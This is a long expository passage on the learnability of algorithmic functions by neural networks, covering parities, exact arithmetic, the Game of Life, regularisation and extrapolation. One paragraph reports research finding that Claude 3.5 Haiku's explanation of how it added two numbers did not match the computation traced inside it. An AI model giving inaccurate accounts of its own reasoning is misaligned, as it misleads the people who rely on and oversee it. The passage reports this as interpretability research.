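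The general claim remains a conjecture, and it excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for normally distributed inputs and a particular family of targets. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and covers training one layer at a time with the weights kept within limits. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows.

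Whether the leap is low depends on the labels. The staircase's label adds the partial parities to the final one, so it takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. Someone who wants to learn the parity of three unknown positions can't train on the staircase instead, because computing its labels requires knowing the positions.

### Parities of a few bits

A parity of k bits out of n is sparse if k is much smaller than n. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Their ReLU networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. They varied the loss function, the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs with the best of four step lengths reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps.

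These targets are much easier than parities of arbitrary subsets. A set of 30 bits has 27,405 four-bit subsets but more than a billion subsets in total, so the parity gradient bound is far less restrictive for these targets.

In most of the networks, the error stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not succeed by random guessing. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and very little on which examples it drew. The largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily during the plateau, while the loss and accuracy barely moved.

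A single neuron shows where this hidden progress comes from. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 31 inputs and all its weights equal 1, and the loss is −y times its output, where y is the parity of four of the bits. The size of the gradient for weight i is the absolute value of the average of yxᵢ over all input strings, with strings that leave the neuron off counted as zero. If position i is in the subset, xᵢ cancels one factor of y, so yxᵢ is a parity of three bits. Otherwise, yxᵢ is a parity of five bits. The neuron's on-off state correlates more strongly with the parity of three bits, so the gradient's size is about 0.0025 for the four relevant weights and 0.0003 for the rest.

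Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. Here the sampling error falls to the size of the gap after about 100,000 examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows like n^(k−1), which is also the conjectured number of steps for a function of leap k.

For even k, they used the gap to prove that a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns every parity of k bits to within any chosen error. The width depends on k and the error but not on n. The proof needs specially chosen starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ examples. Their experiments also succeeded with one example per batch, which the theorem doesn't cover.

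### Width, data and sparse starting weights

A wider network can partly make up for a shortage of training examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports about 200,000 training runs on sparse parities, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Some learned from far fewer than nᵏ examples.

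The same paper gives a lower bound that involves the product of the number of parameters, the number of steps and the number of examples. Roughly, if this product is well below the number of possible subsets, errors no larger than ordinary sampling error can stop training from learning at least one of the parities. A trainer can therefore trade network size against data in the search, using a network of size nᵏ, nᵏ examples, or about n^(k/2) of each.

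The theorems showing that training succeeds use sparse starting weights. Each hidden neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and training can then change all of them. Suppose k = 4 of n = 50 inputs are relevant, and s = 10. The ten inputs a neuron starts with include all four relevant ones with a probability of about 1 in 1,100, so a layer of 10,000 neurons has about nine such neurons. For these neurons, training has to pick out four inputs from ten instead of from 50. This takes on the order of s^(k−1) = 1,000 examples, compared with n^(k−1) = 125,000 for a neuron connected to every input.

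In smaller experiments, starting every neuron with just two nonzero weights worked best. Sparse starting weights build in the assumption that the target depends on few inputs, without specifying which ones.

In some of the narrower networks, success became less likely as the dataset grew. With barely enough data, the networks fitted the training set long before their error on new strings fell, a delay that researchers call grokking.

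### Parity of all the bits

The starting weights can also determine whether training learns the parity of all n bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent on a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns this parity in polynomially many steps if every hidden weight starts randomly at +1 or −1. With Gaussian starting weights and the same loss, noisy gradient descent does no better than chance after any polynomial number of steps. This agrees with Shoshani and Shamir's result for fixed parities.

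With weights of ±1, a neuron's weighted sum counts the positions where w and x differ, since w·x = n − 2m if they differ in m positions. The product of the wᵢxᵢ is +1 if m is even and −1 if m is odd, and it also equals the parity of x times the parity of w. Since w is fixed, the parity of x depends only on the neuron's weighted sum, as it does in the zigzag construction. With Gaussian weights, the sum is no longer a count, and the sums for odd and even strings are mixed together.

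The correlation between the target and a neuron's output is then only polynomially small. With about n⁴ ReLU neurons, one full-batch gradient step on the output weights very probably makes the sign of the network's output correct on all 2ⁿ strings. If each neuron's output is capped at 5, about n² neurons are enough.

Random changes to the ±1 weights don't prevent learning if their standard deviation is at most about 1/n. With changes above a certain constant size, the hidden layer's initial gradient carries almost no information about the parity. Abbe and colleagues don't determine what happens between these two sizes.

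The method works only when the parity includes all the bits or all but a fixed number. If the parity leaves out *a* bits, the proof needs about n^(a+4) neurons, or n^(a+5) if *a* is odd. So the trainer has to know in advance that nearly every input matters. The starting weights supply the count that the algorithm uses, so training only has to find the output weights.

### Labels for intermediate steps

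Labels can also include the results of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that this makes hard parities learnable. Their target is the parity of n/2 unknown positions among n bits, which they divide into a tree of two-bit parities. If n = 8 and the positions are 1, 4, 6 and 7, each example has three labels:

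1. the parity of bits 1 and 4;
2. the parity of bits 6 and 7;
3. the parity of the first two labels, which is the final answer.

Each label is now a function of leap 2. For n = 60, the final parity depends on 30 bits, which could be any of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ subsets. With intermediate labels, training only has to find two relevant values for each label among the 60 inputs and at most 28 earlier labels, so there are at most 3,828 possible pairs.

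Their model is a recurrent ReLU network that reads the input bits and then the labels one at a time, and predicts the next label. For a fixed input length, this is equivalent to a deep feedforward network whose layers share their weights. During training, the network receives the correct earlier labels. After training, it uses its own predictions instead, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities. For 29 steps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, it is at most 2.9 per cent.

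Wies and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches any chosen error in a number of steps polynomial in n. They extend the result to every function computable in polynomial time, if the labels include enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can learn all of these functions from the final answers alone.

Training on intermediate steps requires one label per step for every example. For the parity of 30 bits among 60, that is 29 labels instead of one. For the 64-bit adder that repeats XOR and AND, it would be 8,192. Whoever computes these labels must run the algorithm on every training input, and anyone who can do that could translate the circuit into a network without training. Intermediate labels are more useful when a person can observe the partial results, for instance in someone's written working, but doesn't know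 the rules that produced them.

### Learning addition exactly

The guarantees for sparse parities and intermediate labels allow a small error. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that trained ReLU networks can be correct on every input of a fixed length, with high probability over their random starting weights. The result covers rearranging bits, adding, multiplying, and executing the instruction "subtract and branch if negative". This instruction alone is enough to write any program, although the memory here has a fixed size.

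Their adder works like the one that repeats XOR and AND. The network doesn't see complete sums during training. It sees the local rules, four for each binary place:

- if only the first number has a one, write 1;
- if only the second number has a one, write 1;
- if both have a one, write 0 and record a carry;
- if there is a carry, move it to the next place.

The network needs 40 training examples to learn to add two 10-bit numbers, although there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, pairs of such numbers. It needs 210 examples to learn to multiply them. During addition, an outside program gives the network the current bits, rounds the network's outputs to 0 or 1, and feeds them back in, up to 20 times.

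The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer whose width tends to infinity. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, each weight barely changes during training, and the average output over random starting weights has an exact formula. For a new input, this average is a weighted sum of the training labels. Rules that match the input get a positive weight, and the others get a zero or slightly negative weight. An output bit that should be 1 comes out positive as long as not too many unmatched rules also set that bit. For addition, the proof requires fewer than four such rules, and there is never more than one.

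A single network's output varies around this average because its starting weights are random, so Back de Luca and colleagues train several networks independently and average their outputs before rounding. For rearranging bits, addition and multiplication, the number of networks needed grows at most with the square of the number of bits, so doubling the length may require four times as many. They calculated the limiting averages numerically for all three tasks. They also trained real networks, each with 50,000 hidden neurons, to rearrange bits.

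The input encoding already contains much of the algorithm. It gives each rule its own direction in the input space, at right angles to all the others. The pairs 01, 10 and 11 at one binary place are therefore three unrelated inputs, which removes the difficulty of XOR. The correct output is then the combination of the outputs of all matching rules. Ordinary linear regression on the same 40 examples, without a hidden layer, would also give a positive number for every bit that should be 1 and zero for every other bit.

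The training set lists the rules, and the outside program supplies the loop, the encoding and the rounding. The theorem shows that gradient training on a very wide ReLU network preserves these rules and combines them correctly on inputs outside the training set. Back de Luca and colleagues name the separated rules and the orthogonal encoding as limitations. Longer numbers require more network inputs, so the network has to be trained again.

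### An encoding that does the arithmetic

A different encoding can turn addition into a single multiplication. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, study arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock. They represent each number as one of 97 evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. Multiplying the points for a and b then gives the point for a + b. Their activation function raises its input to a fixed power k instead of applying ReLU. With k = 2, two hidden neurons can multiply the points x and y exactly:

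xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

The choice of k determines which tasks the network can represent, whatever its width. For small positive whole numbers m and r, it can compute ma + rb only if m + r = k. So a network with k = 2 can compute a + b but not a + 2b, and with k = 3 it is the other way round.

Kam and colleagues trained networks on 39 tasks, with five values of k and three random starts each. This kind of algebraic test predicted the outcome in 99.8 per cent of the 585 runs. The networks almost immediately learned the tasks they could represent, and on the others they couldn't fit even the training examples. Once the encoding and activation function match the task, training only has to find a few coefficients.

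On the same tasks, ReLU networks fitted the training data every time, even when the other networks couldn't represent the task. On harder tasks such as ab, they began to give correct answers on new inputs only thousands of steps later. The specialised network learns faster, but only if its designer already knows which kind of arithmetic the task involves.

### When an extra layer helps training

Extra depth can make a function easier to represent without making it easier to learn, as Telgarsky's triangles show. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2022) gives a case where depth makes a function easier both to represent and to learn. The function is 1 for points within a fixed radius of the origin and 0 elsewhere, with the radius between 1 and 2.

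Their network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units and clips z, the weighted sum of the units' outputs, to between 0 and 1. The clip equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so it acts as a small second hidden layer. The first layer's random weights stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only the weights that form z. This sum only needs to fall as the distance from the origin grows. If it falls steeply enough near the boundary, clipping makes the output close to 1 inside and close to 0 outside.

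Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent brings the mean squared error below any chosen ε, with a network size, number of examples and number of steps that are all polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs n. The inputs must come from a distribution that is the same in every direction and meets mild conditions. For one such family of distributions, a network without the clip has an error of at least a constant divided by n⁴ unless its width is exponential in n. For another family, standard gradient descent on networks without the clip doesn't get below a constant error in polynomial time.

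The trained network is never exact, because the target jumps at the boundary. The designer also built the decisive step into the architecture by putting the clip where a sharp boundary was needed.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Malach and colleagues, since the second nonlinearity turns a rough approximation into an accurate one. But depth doesn't always work by refining what a shallower network has already learned. Barak and colleagues report that deeper networks with polynomial activations learned a parity almost perfectly when all their layers were trained together, and did no better than chance when trained one layer at a time.

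## How trained networks differ from constructed ones

For a few tasks, researchers have both built an exact network by hand and trained networks on examples, so they can compare the two. Conway's Game of Life is one of the simplest cases, because its exact network needs only three hidden neurons for each cell of the board.

### The Game of Life

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive (1) or dead (0). A cell's next state depends on its own state c and on N, the number of live cells among its eight neighbours. The cell is alive at the next step if N = 3, or if N = 2 and c = 1. Otherwise it is dead.

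Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights that carry out this rule:

h₁ = ReLU(N + c/10 − 3), h₂ = ReLU(N + c − 2), output = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁).

| c | N | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

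The neuron h₂ turns on when there are enough neighbours, and h₁ cancels it when there are too many. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every cell. It has 25 weights, counting constants, two of which belong to a final sigmoid that only pushes the output towards 0 or 1. Stacking n copies of the hidden layers computes n steps with 23n + 2 weights.

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this minimal shape from random starting weights, each on a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. They counted a run as a success only if the network predicted every cell correctly. About 4.7 per cent of the runs succeeded, which is three out of 64. They then widened the hidden layers and tried up to five steps:

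| Steps | Weights in the minimal network | Success at minimal size | Width at which most runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.7 per cent | 3 times the minimum |
| 2 | 48 | none | 4 times the minimum |
| 3 to 5 | 71 to 117 | none | more than 24 times the minimum |

At three times the minimal width, the one-step network has 85 weights. At four times the minimal width, the two-step network has 453.

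Dead neurons may explain some of the failures. In the minimal network, everything passes through the single neuron in the second layer. Its inputs h₁ and h₂ are never negative, so the neuron is dead from the start if its two incoming weights and its constant are all negative. With normally distributed starting weights, this happens in at least one start in eight, which still leaves most of the failures unexplained.

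Springer and Kenyon connect the benefit of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well because it contains a small subnetwork that happens to start with favourable weights. The triple-width network contains 45 overlapping copies of the minimal network, because any two of its six first-layer neurons can feed any one of its three second-layer neurons. This may be why more than half of its runs succeeded. With three separate copies of the minimal network, at least one would succeed in only about 13 per cent of runs.

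The minimal network was also sensitive to its starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to successful training and reversed the sign of one chosen at random, training failed about 20 per cent of the time. With four to six reversals, it failed more than half the time. When they reversed one sign in a network that had already learned the rule, further training failed to restore the rule in about 90 per cent of cases.

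The density of live cells in the training boards also affected how often networks learned the rule. If 80 per cent of the cells are alive, only about 1 per cent are alive one step later, so a network that always predicts death is right about 99 per cent of the time. When 35 per cent of cells were alive, the minimal network learned the rule in 14 per cent of runs, about twice the rate at 40 per cent and three times the rate at 30 per cent. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best density is about 38 per cent, which leaves the most live cells after one step, so the decisive cases appear most often. With 128 runs at each density, 14 per cent is only about 18 successes, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

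*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports no success in training the minimal network on three or more steps. Genetic algorithms and other gradient-free methods behaved similarly in its experiments, which suggests that working weights for a network this small are difficult to find by any of these methods.

A different activation function may help. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) points out that the game's rule is non-monotonic, since adding neighbours first brings a cell to life and then kills it. A ReLU network needs separate neurons for the rise and the fall. The paper reports that polynomial activation functions make the one-step rule much easier to learn.

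### Exact weights that are not an optimum

Training can also move a network away from an exact solution it already has. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the probability of each possible next symbol. After an a, the next symbol is another a with probability 0.7 or the first b with probability 0.3.

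Researchers built an LSTM, a recurrent network that stores numbers in a memory between steps, by hand to process strings of n a's followed by n b's. It adds 1 to its memory for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, so it can predict the end of the string correctly for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these learned to count, but its counter drifted, and it failed at n = 73. The longest training string had n = 21.

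The usual training loss for this task is cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The true probabilities don't generally minimise this loss on a finite sample. If the true probability of b is 0.3 but b comes next in 310 of 1,000 training cases, predicting 0.31 gives a lower training loss than predicting 0.3. An LSTM trained without any safeguard against overfitting reached a loss of 0.357, slightly below the exact network's 0.358, but its test accuracy was 65 per cent instead of 100.

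People often use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to prevent overfitting. L1 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds λ times the sum of their squares. The exact LSTM does badly under both because it uses weights of 127 and more to push its gates very close to 0 or 1. With an L2 penalty and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss Lan and colleagues found near the exact network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the best trained network.

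Nearly all of that difference comes from the penalty. Lan and colleagues did not test λ below 0.1, so their result depends partly on how large they made the exact network's weights and how heavily they penalised those weights. However, they cite a 2023 proof by El-Naggar and colleagues that a simple recurrent network with a ReLU layer does not minimise common loss functions when it counts exactly.

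As an alternative, Lan and colleagues propose minimum description length (MDL), which measures complexity as the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. They write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 = 1/10 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 = 1117/50,000 takes 57. An L2 penalty, by contrast, is lower for 0.02234 because it is smaller.

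Under MDL, the exact LSTM had the lowest total in the region explored around it, at 3,920 bits, compared with 5,880 near the best trained network. The search covered only a two-dimensional slice of the weight space, so better solutions may exist elsewhere. Gradient descent can't minimise description length directly, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when training starts from exact weights. They built exact recurrent networks for six formal languages. For three of them, they could also continue with gradient descent, for 1,000 passes through the data. The table shows how far the loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum, in per cent:

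| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The test loss rose in all nine cases. Without a penalty, the training loss fell slightly, so the weights were adapting to chance features of the training sample. With L1, the training loss rose too, because the penalty pulled the weights away from values that fitted the data. The increase in test loss without a penalty was small, λ = 1 is a strong penalty, and each result comes from a single random seed.

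Abudy and colleagues used an evolutionary search to minimise description length. The search kept the exact networks or replaced them with shorter ones that performed almost as well. The replacements weren't always exact. For a small fragment of English, the shorter network assigned zero probability to a symbol that could occur.

The outlook is better for a ReLU network that has to match a fixed function such as max_n. If the labels contain no noise, the exact weights have zero squared error on every training set. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent that starts from these weights stays there, unless the loss includes a penalty. Take the one-neuron network ReLU(wx) with the target ReLU(x), and suppose the training inputs are positive and their squares average 1. The loss with an L2 penalty is

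(w − 1)² + λw²,

which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, training moves w from the exact value of 1 to about 0.99, and the output becomes about 1 per cent too small for every positive input. Anyone who wants to preserve an exact solution should therefore remove the penalty before training ends.

### How many linear pieces training uses

Telgarsky's triangles show that a ReLU network with one input and 20 neurons can have 1,024 linear pieces. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that networks with random weights have far fewer. The average number of pieces is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, up to constants that depend on the scale of the weights. Depth does not increase this bound. A random network with one input and 20 neurons should therefore have on the order of 20 pieces.

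In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the number of regions stayed close to this level during training, even when the networks had to memorise their data. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* cites their work to support the more general point that a network trained from a given starting point can typically learn fewer functions than it can express. Telgarsky's construction has more regions because each layer stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over itself twice, which random weights are unlikely to do.

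Safran, Vardi and Lee proved in 2022 that training can keep the number of pieces small in shallow networks with one input. They studied a network with one hidden ReLU layer that learns to sort numbers into two classes, where the correct class is given by the sign of an unknown network with r neurons. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights keep growing but their proportions settle. With high probability, the resulting network classifies every training example correctly and has at most a constant times r linear pieces. The bound doesn't grow with the width of the trained network, so a network with 10,000 neurons still has only a few pieces when r is 5.

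Having few pieces helps the network generalise but doesn't make it exact. The training data only narrow a class boundary down to the gap between two neighbouring examples, so the trained network's boundary may still be slightly off.

### Modular addition on a circle

Researchers reverse-engineer a trained network by tracing the computation through its weights, because its accuracy doesn't show how it computes its answers. Modular addition is one of the tasks they understand best.

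It is easy to construct a network for it. For a and b from 0 to 6, the sum modulo 7 is

a + b − 7 ReLU(a + b − 6) + 7 ReLU(a + b − 7).

For 5 and 4, this gives 9 − 21 + 14 = 2.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add modulo 113 and found that it used a different method from the formula above. The network was a small transformer, the type used in language models, which combines ReLU layers with a mechanism for passing information between input positions. It couldn't use the formula because it received each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

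During training, the network came to represent each number as a point on a circle. Kam and colleagues built such a circle into their input encoding, but here gradient descent produced it. With modulus 7, the method works as follows. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and set θ = 2πk/7. The number a becomes the pair cos(θa), sin(θa), and adding two numbers means adding their angles:

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb),

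sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa) cos(θb) + cos(θa) sin(θb).

The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θ(a + b)) cos(θc) + sin(θ(a + b)) sin(θc).

Since cos(θc) and sin(θc) are constants for each c, this last step is an affine map. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 5 + 4, the scores are:

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
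| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The correct answer's score leads by only 0.38 with one frequency, but by 3.5 with all three. The larger lead helps because ReLU layers can only approximate the products of sines and cosines. The correct answer still has the highest score as long as each score is off by less than 1.75. With modulus 113, the frequency k = 1 would give a lead of only about 0.0015 by itself, but the trained network combined several frequencies.

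The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on new ones. The circles appeared in its weights around the time it began to get new pairs right, which is another case of grokking. The training loss was already close to its minimum, so it did little to drive the switch from memorising to this method. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as an L2 penalty does, caused the switch.

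Weight decay therefore favoured a general algorithm here, while the L2 penalty moved the counting networks away from one. This is probably because the circles need less total weight than a memorised table, whereas the hand-built counter needs very large weights.

### Addition in a language model

Large language models also learn to add without being programmed with the rules. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

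A constructed adder instead computes every carry. The model's method avoids this, but if its estimate is too far off, the answer has the right last digit and the wrong tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the computation they had traced. Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

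### Deep learning as a search for simple programs

Many people at AI laboratories and in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, suspect that deep learning succeeds because training searches for simple programs that explain the data, and that modular addition is one example of this. A program here is a computation that combines small steps, each of which uses only a few values, as a circuit does.

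The theoretical ideal behind this hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s. It considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, and even approximate versions take exponential time. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent often reaches similar results in practical time.

The most direct evidence comes from reverse engineering. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron that responds to cars receives strong input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also reuses simple parts such as edge detectors for many kinds of object.

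In 2017, Zhang and colleagues provided indirect evidence by training the same image classifier once on correct labels and once on random ones. It fitted both sets of training data but generalised only from the correct labels. On the program view, this is because correct labels have a short explanation, while the network can only memorise random ones. However, a bias towards smooth functions could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show a bias towards short programs in particular.

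The hypothesis could also explain why larger networks often generalise better, since extra neurons may make a simple solution easier to find. The Game of Life experiments are consistent with this explanation, because wider networks learn the same rule far more often than narrower ones.

Supporters concede that clean examples are rare. In large language models, current methods usually explain only a small part of the computation. Supporters reply that the program may exist at a level these methods miss, just as measuring individual transistors reveals little about the video game a computer is running. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

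They also lack a precise definition of the program in a network. Programs are discrete, while weights change continuously. If two sets of weights carry out different programs, moving gradually from one set to the other gives no obvious point at which the program changes. Dead neurons may offer a clue, because a network that contains them behaves like a smaller one. The complexity of what a network computes can therefore vary while its number of weights stays the same.

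### Objections to the program view

Parity is a counterexample to any strong version of the hypothesis. A program that computes the parity of a subset of 30 inputs needs only 30 bits to specify the subset and a single line for the rest, yet gradient descent from ordinary starting weights fails to find it. Pseudorandom functions are also counterexamples, because they have short programs but should look random to any efficient learner. An ideal learner that weighted every program by its length would find both.

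Supporters accept these examples and say the order in which a network learns things must matter. Gradient descent may favour programs it can build in stages, as it does with the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues. If so, the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to low leap complexity than to short program length.

Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language used to write it. When Abudy and colleagues trained the exact network for a's and b's without a penalty, its description grew 20-fold, from 274 to 5,524 bits, while its test loss rose by only about 0.1 per cent. But their measure counts every digit of every weight, so replacing 1 with 0.998 lengthens the description even if it hardly affects the output. A measure that ignored such changes might show almost no increase, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which measure to use.

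Some critics prefer to talk about simple functions instead of simple programs, because two networks that compute the same function on every input generalise equally well, however they compute it. Supporters reply that the internal method still affects training. For example, the three-neuron and four-neuron networks for max(x, y) compute the same function, but their gradients differ, so further training on a new target would change them in different ways.

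Other critics doubt that simplicity is the whole explanation. Architecture and training data strongly affect how well networks generalise, which suggests that training relies on other biases too. A specialist in program synthesis, the field that generates programs automatically, objected that the basic claim is hardly new, since researchers there already describe program learning as a general form of curve fitting. He expected trained networks to resemble programs produced by simulated evolution, which have some reusable parts with many fragile connections between them and are fairly simple but not the simplest possible.

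## What happens on inputs unlike the training data

The functions max(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal everywhere on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (3, 0), the first returns 3 and the second returns 5. If all the training examples come from the square, both functions have zero loss however many examples there are, so the training procedure determines which function the network computes outside the square.

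The starting weights can affect what the network computes outside the training data. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − 1) outputs zero on the whole square, so if a network starts with it, gradient descent never changes it. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink its contribution towards zero.

### Straight lines far from the data

The points a + tv for t ≥ 0 form a ray from the point a in the direction v. Along any such ray, the output of a ReLU network is an affine function of t once t is large enough.

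The proof goes layer by layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer applies ReLU to p + qt, for some constants p and q. If q is positive, this sum is positive for all large t, and the neuron outputs it unchanged. If q is negative, the sum is negative for all large t, and the neuron outputs 0. If q is zero, the output is constant. In each case, the output is affine for all large t. Neurons in the next layer receive sums of such outputs, which are also affine for large t, so the same argument applies to them. Since the network has finitely many neurons, there is a distance beyond which all of them, and the network's output, are affine.

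The 14-neuron network that squares the integers from 0 to 32, for example, follows the line 48n − 512 from 32 onwards, so it is wrong at 64. No choice of weights can avoid this kind of failure, because n² never becomes linear. The maximum doesn't have this problem because it is linear along every ray from the origin, since max(tx₁, tx₂) = t · max(x₁, x₂) for t ≥ 0.

The proof doesn't establish how far away the straight part begins, so a network could in principle follow a curve well beyond its training data before it straightens out.

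### Which targets trained networks extrapolate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs along rays outside that range. The lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case.

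They also proved a theorem for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, in the neural tangent kernel regime. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of that constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In experiments, networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

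A trained network can therefore only be expected to extrapolate targets that are nearly linear along rays from the origin. The experiments agreed with this:

| Target | Linear along rays from the origin | Extrapolated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | yes | yes, with suitable training data |
| The sum of the inputs' absolute values | yes | yes, with suitable training settings |
| A quadratic function | no | no |
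| The sum of cos(2πxᵢ) | no | no |
| The sum of the inputs' square roots | no | no |

Suppose a network fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and then continues along the tangent. At x = 3 it returns 1 + 2 · 2 = 5 instead of 9, and the error keeps growing as x increases.

Even for a linear target, the training data must cover enough directions. If the target is x and every training input is positive, ReLU(x) fits the data perfectly but returns 0 at −5. Xu and colleagues proved that a network in the same regime converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the training inputs come from a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. A cube centred on the origin meets this condition, but the unit square above doesn't, because it contains no points with a negative coordinate. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was much larger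 when one input was constant during training or some inputs were always negative.

In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough to determine the linear function exactly if they consist of d orthogonal vectors and their negatives. This result also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime.

The activation function affects which target functions a network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and the activation function x² extrapolated quadratic functions well, but deeper networks didn't, because each additional layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

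### The lowest-degree function that fits

Bit strings have no far-away region, but training may leave out some combinations of bits. As in the definition of leap complexity, write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in the training data. Then x₁x₂ and x₂ agree on every example, and so does every mixture

(1 − a)x₂ + a x₁x₂.

The number a is called the leakage. If a = 0, the network has learned x₂, which has the wrong sign on every string with x₁ = −1.

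Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that training often leads to a function close to x₂. They define the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits all the training data and puts as little weight as possible on products of many bits. They compare candidates by the sum of their squared coefficients on the longest products, with ties broken by the same sum for the next longest, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

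For the majority of three votes, suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The true function contains the product x₁x₂x₃, but the minimum-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

It gives the correct majority for all six combinations of votes in the data. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, it returns 1 or −3, depending on voter 3, but the true majority is −1 in both cases.

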